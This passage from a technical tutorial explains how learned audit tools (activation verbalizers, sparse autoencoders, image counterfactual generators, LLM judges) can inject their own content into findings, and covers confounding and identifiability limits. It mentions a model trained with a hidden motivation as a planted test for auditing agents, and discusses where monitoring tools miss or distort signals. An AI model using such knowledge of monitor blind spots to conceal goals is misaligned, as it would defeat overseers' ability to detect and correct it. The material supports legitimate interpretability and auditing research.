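# Auditing AI models with learned tools: separating what the target does from what the tool adds

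## How a learned tool can put its own content into an audit

An audit of an AI model investigates how the model behaves and what inside it produces that behavior. Large models generate far more text and internal data than people can read, so auditors increasingly use other trained models for part of the work. One model may generate test images, and another may describe a network's internal numbers in English. A model used this way is a *learned audit tool*, the model under audit is the *target*, and a *finding* is a claim about the target that the audit reports. Some of what a learned tool reports can come from its own training data and assumptions. An *artifact* is a finding, or part of one, that comes from the tool rather than the target.

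In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a reading tool add its own content. They invented people such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from "Veloria" and whose favorite sport is "Zephyrball", and trained one language model, the reader, on their biographies. Then they gave the names to a second model, the target, which had not been trained on the biographies, and had the reader describe the target's internal state. The target held no facts about these people, so a faithful reader would have scored zero. With one reading method, the reader gave the correct favorite food 45% of the time and the correct country 12% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so 12% is close to guessing. But even a guess of "Veloria" has to come from the reader, because the target was never taught that word.

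### Four families of tool

Two of the four families work on *activations*, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The model turns each word or word fragment into a list, then passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. Activations hold whatever the model has computed about the text so far, but the individual numbers have no labels. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in a brain, which is also hard to read directly.

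An *input generator* makes test inputs that differ in a chosen respect, so the auditor can see how the target responds. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with seven controls, one for each skin-lesion feature on a clinical checklist, and used it to audit classifiers that detect melanoma. Moving the pigmentation control from 0 to 1 raised a separate evaluator's pigmentation reading by 3.2 standard deviations, but it also raised the reading for a different feature, blue-whitish veil, by 7.2. The tool could not vary the two features separately, a problem called *entanglement*. The classifiers' melanoma scores rose too, but the evidence does not show that pigmentation alone caused the rise.

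*Feature dictionaries* break activations into parts. The usual kind is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation from a few active entries. A person or another model then names each entry based on the inputs that activate it most strongly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work by Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable features in untrained language models with random weights.

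A *verbalizer* is a language model that receives the target's activations and describes them in words. Some verbalizers, called activation oracles, answer an auditor's questions. Others, called natural language autoencoders, write a description without being asked a question. Anthropic reports that one such description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Anthropic's post introducing activation oracles warns of a subtler case. The target may register several details about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, while the oracle infers this from the details and reports that the user is Irish.

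The fourth family consists of agents and judges. An *auditing agent* is a language model that questions or inspects the target over many steps and writes a report. A *judge* is a language model that scores transcripts or reports. A judge can approve a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, and more so when the judge and target come from the same company. Agents often use the other tools and inherit their errors.

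### Where the content of a report comes from

Write M for the target and x for the input. The target turns the input into a signal, a = M(x), which may be an activation, an answer or a score. The tool T takes the signal and a question q and produces a report, r = T(a, q). With an input generator the order differs: the tool makes x to suit q, and r is the resulting change in M(x). Either way, the target can influence the report only through a. Everything else in r has another origin, and there are five places to look:

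- The target itself. What M has learned and computed is what the auditor wants to find in r.
- The input. Activations carry a great deal of the text that produced them. Li and colleagues trained a network to rebuild the text from a full set of activations, and it returned "released in the United States on May 2, 2003" word for word. A verbalizer can do the same implicitly and answer from the recovered text, which is *text inversion*.
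- The tool's training data. These shape the *tool prior*, meaning what the tool would tend to report before it receives any signal from the target. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, began by training their verbalizer on text summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. The summaries' style, short paragraphs under bold headings, persisted through all later training.
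- The tool's training objective. A natural language autoencoder pairs the verbalizer with a reconstructor, AR, that turns the description z back into an activation. Training minimizes the squared distance ‖a − AR(z)‖², and a false statement costs nothing if the rebuilt activation stays the same. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a test that flipped the salient specific claims in such descriptions one at a time. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of them. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) adds that training on this objective makes descriptions more useful for predicting behavior and, at the same time, fuller of unsupported details.
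- The question or the grading rubric. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a judge decide whether each description concerned the threat under audit. In one dataset of attacks, the prompt told the target to protect an access code. The judge answered yes at 68% to 86% of text positions, because a target that was simply obeying its instructions also satisfied the question.

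### Three basic checks

A finding is about the target to the extent that the report r changes when the auditor replaces M with another model M′ and holds everything else fixed. The auditor therefore compares T(M(x), q) with T(M′(x), q). Many tools sample their text at random, so the auditor also needs to know how much r varies when nothing has changed. The result also depends on the choice of M′. If both models have the property being audited, a good tool correctly gives the same report for both. The best M′ therefore lacks that property but otherwise closely resembles M.

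Swapping the target applies the definition directly. Torrielli and colleagues used three fine-tuned versions of each of four base models. Each version hints at its own secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They applied each base model's verbalizer, unchanged, to its three versions. At positions where all three had processed identical text, the descriptions contained the version's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. Because the text and the tool were the same for all three versions, neither text inversion nor the tool prior can explain the difference.

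A successful swap shows that something in M drives the report, but not that the report describes it correctly. For example, two melanoma classifiers may respond differently to Rahman and colleagues' pigmentation control because they differ in how they treat pigment or in how they treat veil. An unchanged report is also ambiguous, because the tool may have ignored the signal or may be too coarse to detect a real difference.

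The auditor can instead keep the same target and change the tool. Li and colleagues gave two verbalizers a Llama model's activations on a sentence about paella in the Balearic Islands and asked for the dish's country of origin. The expected answer was Spain, but the verbalizer built on Llama answered the Balearic Islands, and the one built on Ministral, another company's model, answered Japan. When two tools disagree like this, at least one has added something of its own, but the auditor can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

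A cleaner version of the check changes only the tool's starting data. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two autoencoders on the same target, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's ordinary guesses about what the model was processing, and the other from guesses that Claude was told to make false. After training, their reconstruction scores were almost the same, at 70% and 68% of the variation in the activations, but a judge found 7.6% of the first tool's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. This is a problem of *identifiability*, which means whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. An impossibility theorem shows that some kinds of data would not. However, content from the starting data does not always survive training. When the same paper added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every starting guess, training removed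 it within 100 steps, probably because descriptions have a length limit and a constant sentence does not help rebuild an activation.

An auditor can remove the target's signal in several ways, which test different things. Giving the tool a blank or unrelated activation exposes the tool prior. A *text-only baseline*, a comparison model that sees the text but no activations, measures how much of the report the input alone supports. A *null model* is a target or tool that lacks the structure of interest, for instance because its weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example using an untrained copy of the language model BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier fitted to the untrained model's activations still predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance, because the random network had preserved usable word patterns from the input.

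Auditors often need to compare the size of a target's response with that of a null model. Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, and the audit returned statistically significant responses for these as well. After correction for scale, the genuine melanoma classifiers responded to the pigmentation control about four times as strongly. That excess is the evidence, since significance alone showed little. A finding loses its support if a null model produces it at full strength. If the null model produces no effect, the auditor learns that the target's training matters, but entanglement is still possible.

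### Why agreement can have a common cause

A tool's report can match a second tool's report, or what auditors already know about the target, even when the tool has detected nothing, though auditors often find such agreement reassuring. This can happen when the target and the tool share training data. The data can affect the report through the target and the signal the tool reads, or directly through the tool's own training. If the data contains a fact, the target may learn it and the tool may report it without any information passing between them.

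D is then a *confounder*, a third factor that produces an association which an observer mistakes for an effect. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) gives a formal definition. Let P record whether the target has a property, and let r_p be the report that would appear if an experimenter set P to the value p. There is no confounding, given a set of background variables S, when r_p is statistically independent of P among cases with the same S. A confounder is a variable, fixed before P, that belongs to some minimal set S that meets this condition. In the diagram, the confounding occurs through a *backdoor path*, one that starts with an arrow into P. The path runs from P back to D, then to the tool and the report. Holding the tool fixed while swapping the target closes that path. Training the property into targets chosen at random also closes it, since D then no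 longer determines which targets have the property. Neither step helps if the tool's reports don't distinguish P from some other property that the same data gave the target.

The experiment with invented people illustrates the common cause. When Li and colleagues trained both the target and the verbalizer on the biographies, the verbalizer answered correctly about 24% of the time, averaged over six attributes. With a target that had not been trained on them, the average was about 27%. The comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the target's knowledge contributed to the answers. An auditor who saw only the first result might have thought the verbalizer was reading that knowledge from the target.

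Shared data can bias judges as well. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, fine-tuned small models on 30,000 responses from one of three large models, then used the large models as judges. Each judge tended to favor its own student, the small model trained on its responses. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 judged students built on Mistral-7B, the win rate a judge gave its own student exceeded the two judges' average by 23.6%. The bias was absent for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The bias grew with the share of the judge's own text in the training mix, which is good evidence that the data caused it.

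Rahman and colleagues had the same problem in their own design. One model had supplied the labels for both the generator's training and the control classifiers that tested it, so a single labeling error could have made the two agree. When they repeated the test with labels from a second model, three of the four concepts passed again, and the fourth had too few usable image pairs to test.

Using tools from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly judges' errors correlate. If n judges have an average error correlation ρ, they provide roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were individually more accurate, but their correlation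 was 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4. Kim and colleagues found that when two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Neither study establishes that shared training data causes these correlations, but whatever the cause, an auditor who counts each vote as independent overestimates the evidence.

### False, distorted and missed findings

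A false finding attributes to the target something it lacks, as when the reader supplied Gravos Brixuna's home country. The three checks work best on these errors, because the report tends to stay the same when the target's signal is removed.

Distorted findings are harder to catch because they start from a real signal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed that a description of text about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested one released autoencoder, using its own reconstructor to score descriptions. The true description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than descriptions with a single altered claim only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance with 35 cases. Such a tool would do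 well when the auditor swaps one signal for a very different one, but the details of its descriptions would still be unreliable.

Distortion can also make an audit attribute one property's effect to another. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, built a toy image generator in which changing the drawing style also changed an object's size. An audit with this generator would have overstated the target's sensitivity to style and understated its sensitivity to size. The statistic for style rose from 2.4 with a clean generator to 7.1 with the faulty one, while the statistic for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6.

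When a tool misses something, the report contains nothing to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles, and notes that an oracle can assign non-negligible probability to the right word without ever producing it. More training does not reliably fix misses. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that results on all their auditing tests improved early in a verbalizer's training, but some later got worse. To count misses, an auditor needs a target with a known secret, called a *planted behavior*. Anthropic ran such a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation. Auditing agents found the motivation less than 3% of the time without a natural language autoencoder and 12% to 15% of the time with one.

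## Deciding what the evidence could identify

Before running a learned tool, an auditor can often work out whether the planned data could support the finding. Sometimes two different accounts of the target fit every possible observation equally well. A tool will still report one of them, and its design and training determine which one. Identifiability theory describes when this happens. Its most useful results for auditors concern *disentanglement*, the task of recovering separate underlying factors from observations that mix them.

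A photograph of a skin lesion, for example, depends on the lesion's pigment and size, the lighting and the camera. A disentangled tool would have one internal variable for each, so a change in lighting alone would affect only the lighting variable. Researchers share this intuition but have not agreed on a formal definition of disentanglement, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) note in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

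### Two descriptions of the same data

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition. A statistical model with parameters θ assigns a probability distribution P_θ to the observations. The model is identifiable if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂, meaning that different parameters always give different distributions. In one of their examples, a computer simulates a coin flip by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and shows heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. After a million flips, an observer can estimate this ratio accurately but still can't distinguish μ = 1, σ = 2 from μ = 10, σ = 20. A better estimation method would not help, because the problem is in the model and the kind of data.

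The same thing can happen to an audit. Suppose that images of lesions vary in two independent factors, pigment z₁ and size z₂, and that each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The probability density of a pair (z₁, z₂) depends only on z₁² + z₂², and this sum equals u² + v². So u and v are also independent standard normal variables. For any image generator with controls for z₁ and z₂, there is therefore a second generator with controls for u and v that undoes the rotation and then draws the same image. The two generators produce the same images with the same frequencies.

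Let the target's score be z₁, so that the target uses pigment and ignores size. With the original generator, raising z₁ by one unit raises the score by one, and changing z₂ has no effect. With the twin, the score is (u + v)/√2. Raising either control by one unit raises the score by about 0.71, and each control accounts for half of the score's variance. An auditor using the twin would report that the target relies equally on two properties. Rotating by other angles would give any split between 100/0 and 0/100.

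Collecting more unlabeled images would not show which description is right, because both generators predict the same images. Both also correctly predict the target's score on every image. The auditor goes wrong by treating the tool's variables as the real properties of lesions. If lesions did vary along u and v, the equal split would be correct.

### The two impossibility results

The example depends on the normal distribution, which looks the same from every direction. If z₁ and z₂ were instead spread evenly over a square, the rotation would turn the square into a diamond. Then u could reach its largest value only where v was zero, so u and v would no longer be independent, and an auditor could reject them. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) relies on the data not being normal in this way. It assumes the data x are a linear mixture of independent sources, x = As. A sum of independent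 variables tends to look more normal than its parts, so ICA searches for the directions in which the data look least normal. If the sources are non-normal and the matrix A is invertible, ICA recovers the sources up to order, sign and scale.

Image generators and neural networks mix their inputs nonlinearly, and there the clue fails. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if nothing restricts the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and that these differ in more than order and scale. The result assumes independent sources and observations drawn independently from a single distribution. A construction that Georges Darmois devised in the early 1950s explains why. Take two measurements, x₁ and x₂:

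1. Choose x₁ as the first component.
2. For each case, compute the percentile of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁.
3. The percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 100 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. Use it as the second component.

The two components together still determine x₁ and x₂, so the procedure loses no information. But the choice in step 1 was arbitrary. If the auditor had first transformed the data, for instance by blending x₁ with x₂, the same steps would have produced a different pair of independent components. Finding statistically independent features therefore does not show that a tool has found the real factors.

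Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues applies the idea to disentanglement. Let z consist of at least two independent factors with a joint density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). There are then infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. The proof builds f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile.
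2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. The factors are now independent standard normal variables.
3. Apply a rotation (or reflection) whose matrix has no zero entries. This mixes every factor into every other, and leaves the distribution unchanged for the reason given in the lesion example.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, so that each component returns to its original scale.

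For any generator that uses z, there is another that uses f(z) and produces the same observations. If a tool's variables separate the components of z, they must mix the components of f(z), and we cannot tell from the observations which components are real. The proof also works for factors spread evenly over a square, where a plain rotation fails. Steps 1, 2 and 4 modify the rotation so that it maps the square onto itself, and a matching change to the second generator's function keeps the observations the same.

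*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) gives a broader version of this result for networks that compress data into a few variables and then regenerate the data from them. Such a model is unidentifiable if it assumes one fixed distribution for those variables, whatever the distribution's form. Even if the network learns to match the data perfectly, its internal variables may have no particular meaning.

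### How much the random seed mattered

A theorem about arbitrary data doesn't settle whether real networks find the right factors anyway. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with the methods of the time. They used six training objectives meant to encourage disentanglement, six strengths of each objective and 50 random seeds, on seven datasets of simple images such as shapes, toys and cars. They could score every model because the true factors were known for these images.

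The choice of objective explained on average 37% of the variance in the scores. Objective and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a network's starting point. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels did not reliably identify the good runs. When the researchers used labels on one dataset to choose settings for another, the chosen model matched or beat a randomly selected model 59.3% of the time, compared with 80.7% on the same dataset with a new seed.

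These methods and datasets are now mostly of historical interest, and the numbers don't transfer to current audit tools, but the experiment showed that a reasonable-sounding training objective can influence the result less than chance does. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the study to more than 14,000 models and found that a model can count as disentangled on one score but not on another. A vendor's claim that a tool is "disentangled" therefore means little unless it names the score and the labels used to compute it.

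### What restores identifiability, and at what price

Each known remedy adds information or an assumption that rules out the twins.

The most direct remedy is to label some factors. In the lesion example, pigment is a combination z₁ = a·u + b·v with two unknown weights, and two images with exact pigment labels are normally enough to find both. Real labels contain errors and real relationships are curved, so an audit needs more labeled images, but often far fewer than full labeling would require. Labels identify only the factors they cover. If lesions varied in three normally distributed factors, the other two could still be rotated into each other after pigment was labeled. Labels can also introduce artifacts, which is why Rahman and colleagues repeated their melanoma test with labels from a second model.

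The auditor can use an *auxiliary variable* in place of labels for the factors themselves. This is something else observed with each case, such as a class, a time or a hospital. Suppose pigment has variance 1 in hospital A and 4 in hospital B, while size has variance 1 in both. The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂, so it is zero in hospital A and 1.5 in hospital B. Only z₁ and z₂ are independent in both hospitals, which lets the auditor reject the rotated description.

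Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general version for nonlinear mixtures. The factors must be independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and their distributions must come from a broad standard family and change with that variable. The model then recovers the factors up to a linear transformation and a rescaling of each one. The linear transformation often reduces to a reordering, but not if only the averages change. For example, if hospital B's patients merely had more pigment on average, u and v would be independent at both hospitals and the ambiguity would remain. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof that requires more groups than the data has dimensions, and the groups must differ enough from one another. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) treats data from several environments as another case of the same principle.

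Paired observations can reveal the direction of pigment, because u and v change by equal amounts between two images of the same lesion that differ only in pigment. The auditor has to be sure that nothing else changed. An intervention creates such pairs by setting one factor and leaving the others alone. This requires a control that changes only the intended factor, which an entangled image generator does not provide.

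The auditor can also assume that the mixing function is simple. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that, under some further assumptions, the solution is unique up to a rotation when there are two factors and the mixing function preserves angles. Such restrictions can easily become too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that a smooth function that preserves both angles and lengths around every point must be linear apart from a constant shift, so assuming both excludes all the nonlinear functions that made the problem hard.

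Most feature dictionaries assume *sparsity*, meaning that only a few factors are active in any one observation. If z₁ and z₂ are usually zero and rarely active together, the data lie mostly along two crossing lines. The original description needs one active factor for a typical case and the rotated description needs two, so a method that minimizes the number of active entries selects the original. If the real factors are often active together, the method can select the wrong description.

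### When factors go together

Most of these results assume independent factors, but real properties are often correlated. Theorem 1 covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for correlated ones. Correlation can make the problem worse, because a tool that requires factors to be independent then rules out the correct description, which would otherwise be one of many that fit.

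Suppose that large lesions tend to be darker, with a correlation of 0.8 between pigment and size. The rotated variables u and v are still uncorrelated, with variances of 0.2 and 1.8. A tool that looks for independent variables along perpendicular axes will return u and v. The target still scores pigment alone, but the analysis attributes 90% of the score's variance to v, the sum of pigment and size. An auditor might call v "overall severity" and report that the target tracks it. Running the tool on more images would produce the same finding.

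If the auditor has labels for both pigment and size, a regression of the score on the two factors would give a weight of 1 to pigment and 0 to size. With noisy scores and a correlation of 0.8 between the factors, the regression would need about 1/(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 2.8 times as many images to reach the same precision as it would with uncorrelated factors. If the correlation were perfect, adding more images of the same kind would not separate the factors. The auditor would have to find or make images of small dark lesions and large pale ones, which may be unlike anything the target normally receives.

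When one factor causes another, changing the first alone may not make sense. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pendulum whose shadow depends on its angle and on the position of the light. An image with the light moved and the shadow unchanged would be physically impossible. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (Liu, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) points out that removing the heart from a scan also removes its ventricles. The auditor has to decide whether the finding concerns a factor by itself or together with its consequences, because the answers can differ even with perfect data.

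### Results for language-model activations

Activations contain a lot of information, but that does not solve the problem. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in standard language models, different prompts almost always produce different activations at the last position, and gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from activations. But the rotation from z₁ and z₂ to u and v also loses no information, so a tool can preserve everything in an activation and still divide it into the wrong factors. The paper's result also strengthens the case for text-only baselines.

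A more encouraging result suggests the mixing may be close to linear. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) models text as the product of hidden discrete concepts, such as tense, sentiment or topic. Under that model, the activations of a network trained to predict the next token approximate a linear mixture of terms, one for each concept. Each term is the log probability of the concept's values given the text so far. If this holds for a real target, the theory of linear mixtures becomes relevant and the twins built from curved functions no longer matter. The auditor would still need an assumption such as sparsity to choose among the linear descriptions.

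Several papers prove that sparsity can do this for sparse autoencoders. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes that no data point contains more than a set number of features, along with two further conditions. Under these assumptions, it proves that the smallest set of features that accounts for the data is identifiable, even if the number of features isn't known in advance. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that features can be recovered when they are extremely sparse.

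Real activations may not meet such conditions. Classical results require low *coherence*, meaning that the directions of different features are close to perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, considers high coherence likely unavoidable in large language models. As a remedy, it describes fine-tuning the model and the autoencoder together while forcing the feature directions apart. This may suit a developer who can deploy the modified model, but it changes the auditor's target, so the features may not be those of the model people use. The review adds that even a feature that helps rebuild activations well may not correspond to anything with a distinct causal role.

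Researchers also mean different things by "identifiable". In the classical sense, a method must recover the true features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that nobody can evaluate this without access to the true features, and uses a testable definition instead. Under this definition, an autoencoder is identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same dictionary and activity, apart from order and sign. This requirement is useful because sparse autoencoders often differ between seeds, but it is weaker than the classical one. The tool that reported "overall severity" would meet it, because every run would make the same mistake.

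Testing against known concepts is more informative, but so far the concepts have been simple. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) presents a model with identifiability guarantees and tests it on pairs of words that differ in gender, number, comparison, tense or negation. Within each category, the differences the model found between paired words had an average correlation above 0.86, as one would expect if each concept had a consistent direction. The paper acknowledges that even for these pairs it is hard to ensure that only one concept changes. An auditor would find it much harder to make suitable pairs for deception or a hidden goal.

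### How far the argument reaches

The impossibility theorems concern unsupervised learning on arbitrary data. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues stress that the theorem holds even with infinite data but does not account for the structure of real data. A network's architecture may happen to favor the real factors, so the theorem does not show that every audit fails. It also does not cover the many audits that use labels, chosen inputs or targets with planted behaviors.

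Some findings also remain valid whichever description is correct. In the example with independent factors, the squared weights on the tool's two variables add up to one at every angle of rotation, so an auditor can report how strongly the target responds to pigment and size together without knowing which of them matters. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that finding the right subspace (the set of directions in which the data vary) is not necessarily subject to the ambiguity that affects individual factors. An auditor can also swap the target for a close copy without using any factors. The difficulty arises when a finding names a particular property, such as pigment.

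For those findings, there has to be some basis for selecting among the candidate descriptions. In a learned tool, that basis may be hidden in the architecture or the starting data. The starting data differed, for example, between the two natural language autoencoders, one of which started from ordinary guesses and the other from false ones.

An assumption needs to be testable as well as stated. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample to a published theorem that required, roughly, that every combination of the factors' possible values could occur. The counterexample takes two factors spread evenly over a square and twists the points inside a central disc by an angle that depends on their distance from the center. The twisted factors met all the theorem's conditions but were not the original ones. A revised version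 of the theorem then added an assumption about how two candidate descriptions may relate. Ghosh and colleagues replied that it was unclear what this assumption meant for the process that generates the data, or how far anyone could test it.

### Questions to answer before running a tool

- What exactly will the finding claim? "The target responds to something that differs between these two groups of images" needs much weaker assumptions than "the target relies on pigment".
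- Which other account would produce the same data? The auditor should write down at least one, for example by rotating two factors or replacing the property with a correlated one. If every planned observation would come out the same under both accounts, the plan needs different data.
- What makes the tool prefer one account? The answer may be labels, groups, pairs, sparsity, a restriction on the mixing function or the text the tool started from. If the tool's developer cannot say, the auditor should treat the names of its factors as guesses.
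- Can anyone test that assumption on this target? For labels, a second source can relabel a sample. For pairs, a separate measurement can check whether anything else changed. For sparsity, the auditor can ask how often the supposed factors occur together.
- Does the data include cases where the property and its usual companions come apart? If not, can the auditor make some that the target could plausibly encounter?
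- If the assumption fails, what weaker claim would the same data still support? It is best to write that claim down before seeing the tool's output.

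## Testing generators of counterfactual inputs

An auditor who suspects that a target relies on some property can change that property in an input and see whether the output changes. The edited version is a *counterfactual input*, which should match the original in every respect but one. An audit needs thousands of these, so auditors usually have a generator make them. The procedure has four steps:

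1. Generate an input, such as a photograph of a face.
2. Change one attribute and generate the input again.
3. Record how much the target's output changes.
4. Average the change over many inputs and call it the effect of the attribute.

The last step is valid only if the edit left alone everything else that matters to the target. Suppose the target's score rises by β₁ for each unit of one attribute and by β₂ for each unit of another. An edit meant to move the first attribute by one unit also moves the second by λ units. The audit then measures

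β₁ + λβ₂,

which is the intended effect plus the leak, λ, times the second attribute's effect.

Suppose an auditor tests a smile classifier with an edit that adds one step of makeup but also lengthens the hair by half a step. If one step of makeup raises the smile score by 0.01 and one step of hair length raises it by 0.06, the measured effect is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.04, and three quarters of it comes from the hair. If longer hair instead lowered the score by 0.02 a step, the measured effect would be zero and the auditor would miss a real dependence on makeup. Testing more images would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

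A leak can be larger than the intended change. Rahman and colleagues' pigmentation control moved the veil reading more than twice as far as the pigmentation reading, so λ was 2.25.

An auditor who knows how much each edit changes unintended attributes can correct for those changes. Suppose a second edit, meant to change hair length, changes it by one step and makeup by 0.2 steps. Its measured effect is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.062. Solving this equation together with the one from the first edit gives the true effects per step, 0.01 for makeup and 0.06 for hair length. The correction fails if both edits change makeup and hair length in the same ratio. It also assumes that the effects add up and that no third attribute changes.

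### Separating correlated face attributes

The smile classifier is a real example from an early audit of this kind, *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), by Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues. They trained the classifier on photographs of celebrities. On real photographs, it misclassified 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup as smiling, compared with 12.3% of those without it. The two groups also differ in age, hair and much else, so the researchers used a generator.

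Their generator produces a face from a list of 128 numbers, called a latent code. They trained a linear classifier to separate the codes of 800 faces with heavy makeup from the codes of 800 without, and used the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the makeup edit. They kept smiles equally common in both groups so that the edit would not add a smile.

The smile score changed roughly in proportion to the distance moved along directions such as makeup and youth. Denton and colleagues suggest that a large change in the score may mean the classifier responds to the attribute itself or to something else the edit altered. The second explanation is plausible because the makeup edit sometimes also changed hair length or added or removed a beard. These features go together in the celebrity photographs, and the generator had learned to change them together.

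The researchers themselves inspected the edited faces and found that the mouths had barely changed, but they left larger tests with human raters to future work. If they are right, the classifier responds to something other than the mouth, though the experiment doesn't establish that makeup is the cause.

A year later, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, tested two classifiers that label faces as male or female. They tried to change each attribute separately and had people rate the results. For each attribute, they fitted a linear model that predicts it from the latent code, then adjusted each edit so that the other models' predictions stayed the same. This adjustment stopped edits that shortened the hair from also making faces look more masculine.

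The adjustment is only as good as the linear models, so the team still measured what each edit did. They generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each face on each attribute. Including the 5,000 faces used to find the edits, the team collected 520,000 ratings in about ten hours, at 1.2 cents each, for a total of roughly $6,200. They used the raters' answers rather than the generator's settings as the record of what each image showed. In one example, the raters saw a man although the generator was set to draw a woman.

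The researchers then regressed the classifiers' errors on all the rated attributes, which corrects for many leaks at once. They say the results can be read as causal effects if the regression has roughly the right form, includes every relevant attribute, and leaves out any attribute that the one under study influences.

The generated faces gave different results from an ordinary benchmark of portraits of members of parliament. On the portraits, both classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as commercial systems had in an earlier study. On the generated faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on errors, while hair length, age, facial hair, makeup and gender all had an effect. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference to the portraits, in which almost no light-skinned women had short hair. The benchmark still shows which people in the portraits the classifiers get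 wrong most often, even if hair is the reason.

The null result for skin tone is uncertain because earrings may have hidden a real effect. After collecting the ratings, the team noticed that changing a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which a classifier could use to recognize dark-skinned women more easily. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression could not correct for them. Lengthening men's hair also often added a beard, which probably explains why longer hair did not raise the error rate for men.

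Some audits need people to establish the right answer as well as check the edit. Generated faces have no true identity, so *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) had people judge whether pairs showed the same person. That audit used 48,000 pairs and 555,000 human annotations.

### Asking physicians what changed

Balakrishnan and colleagues chose their attributes in advance. An auditor can instead train a generator to find changes that alter the target's output, and then ask experts what the changes are. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023) with five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, two of which were smartphone apps. They trained ten generators, one for each classifier on close-ups taken through a magnifying skin scope and one for each on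 ordinary photographs.

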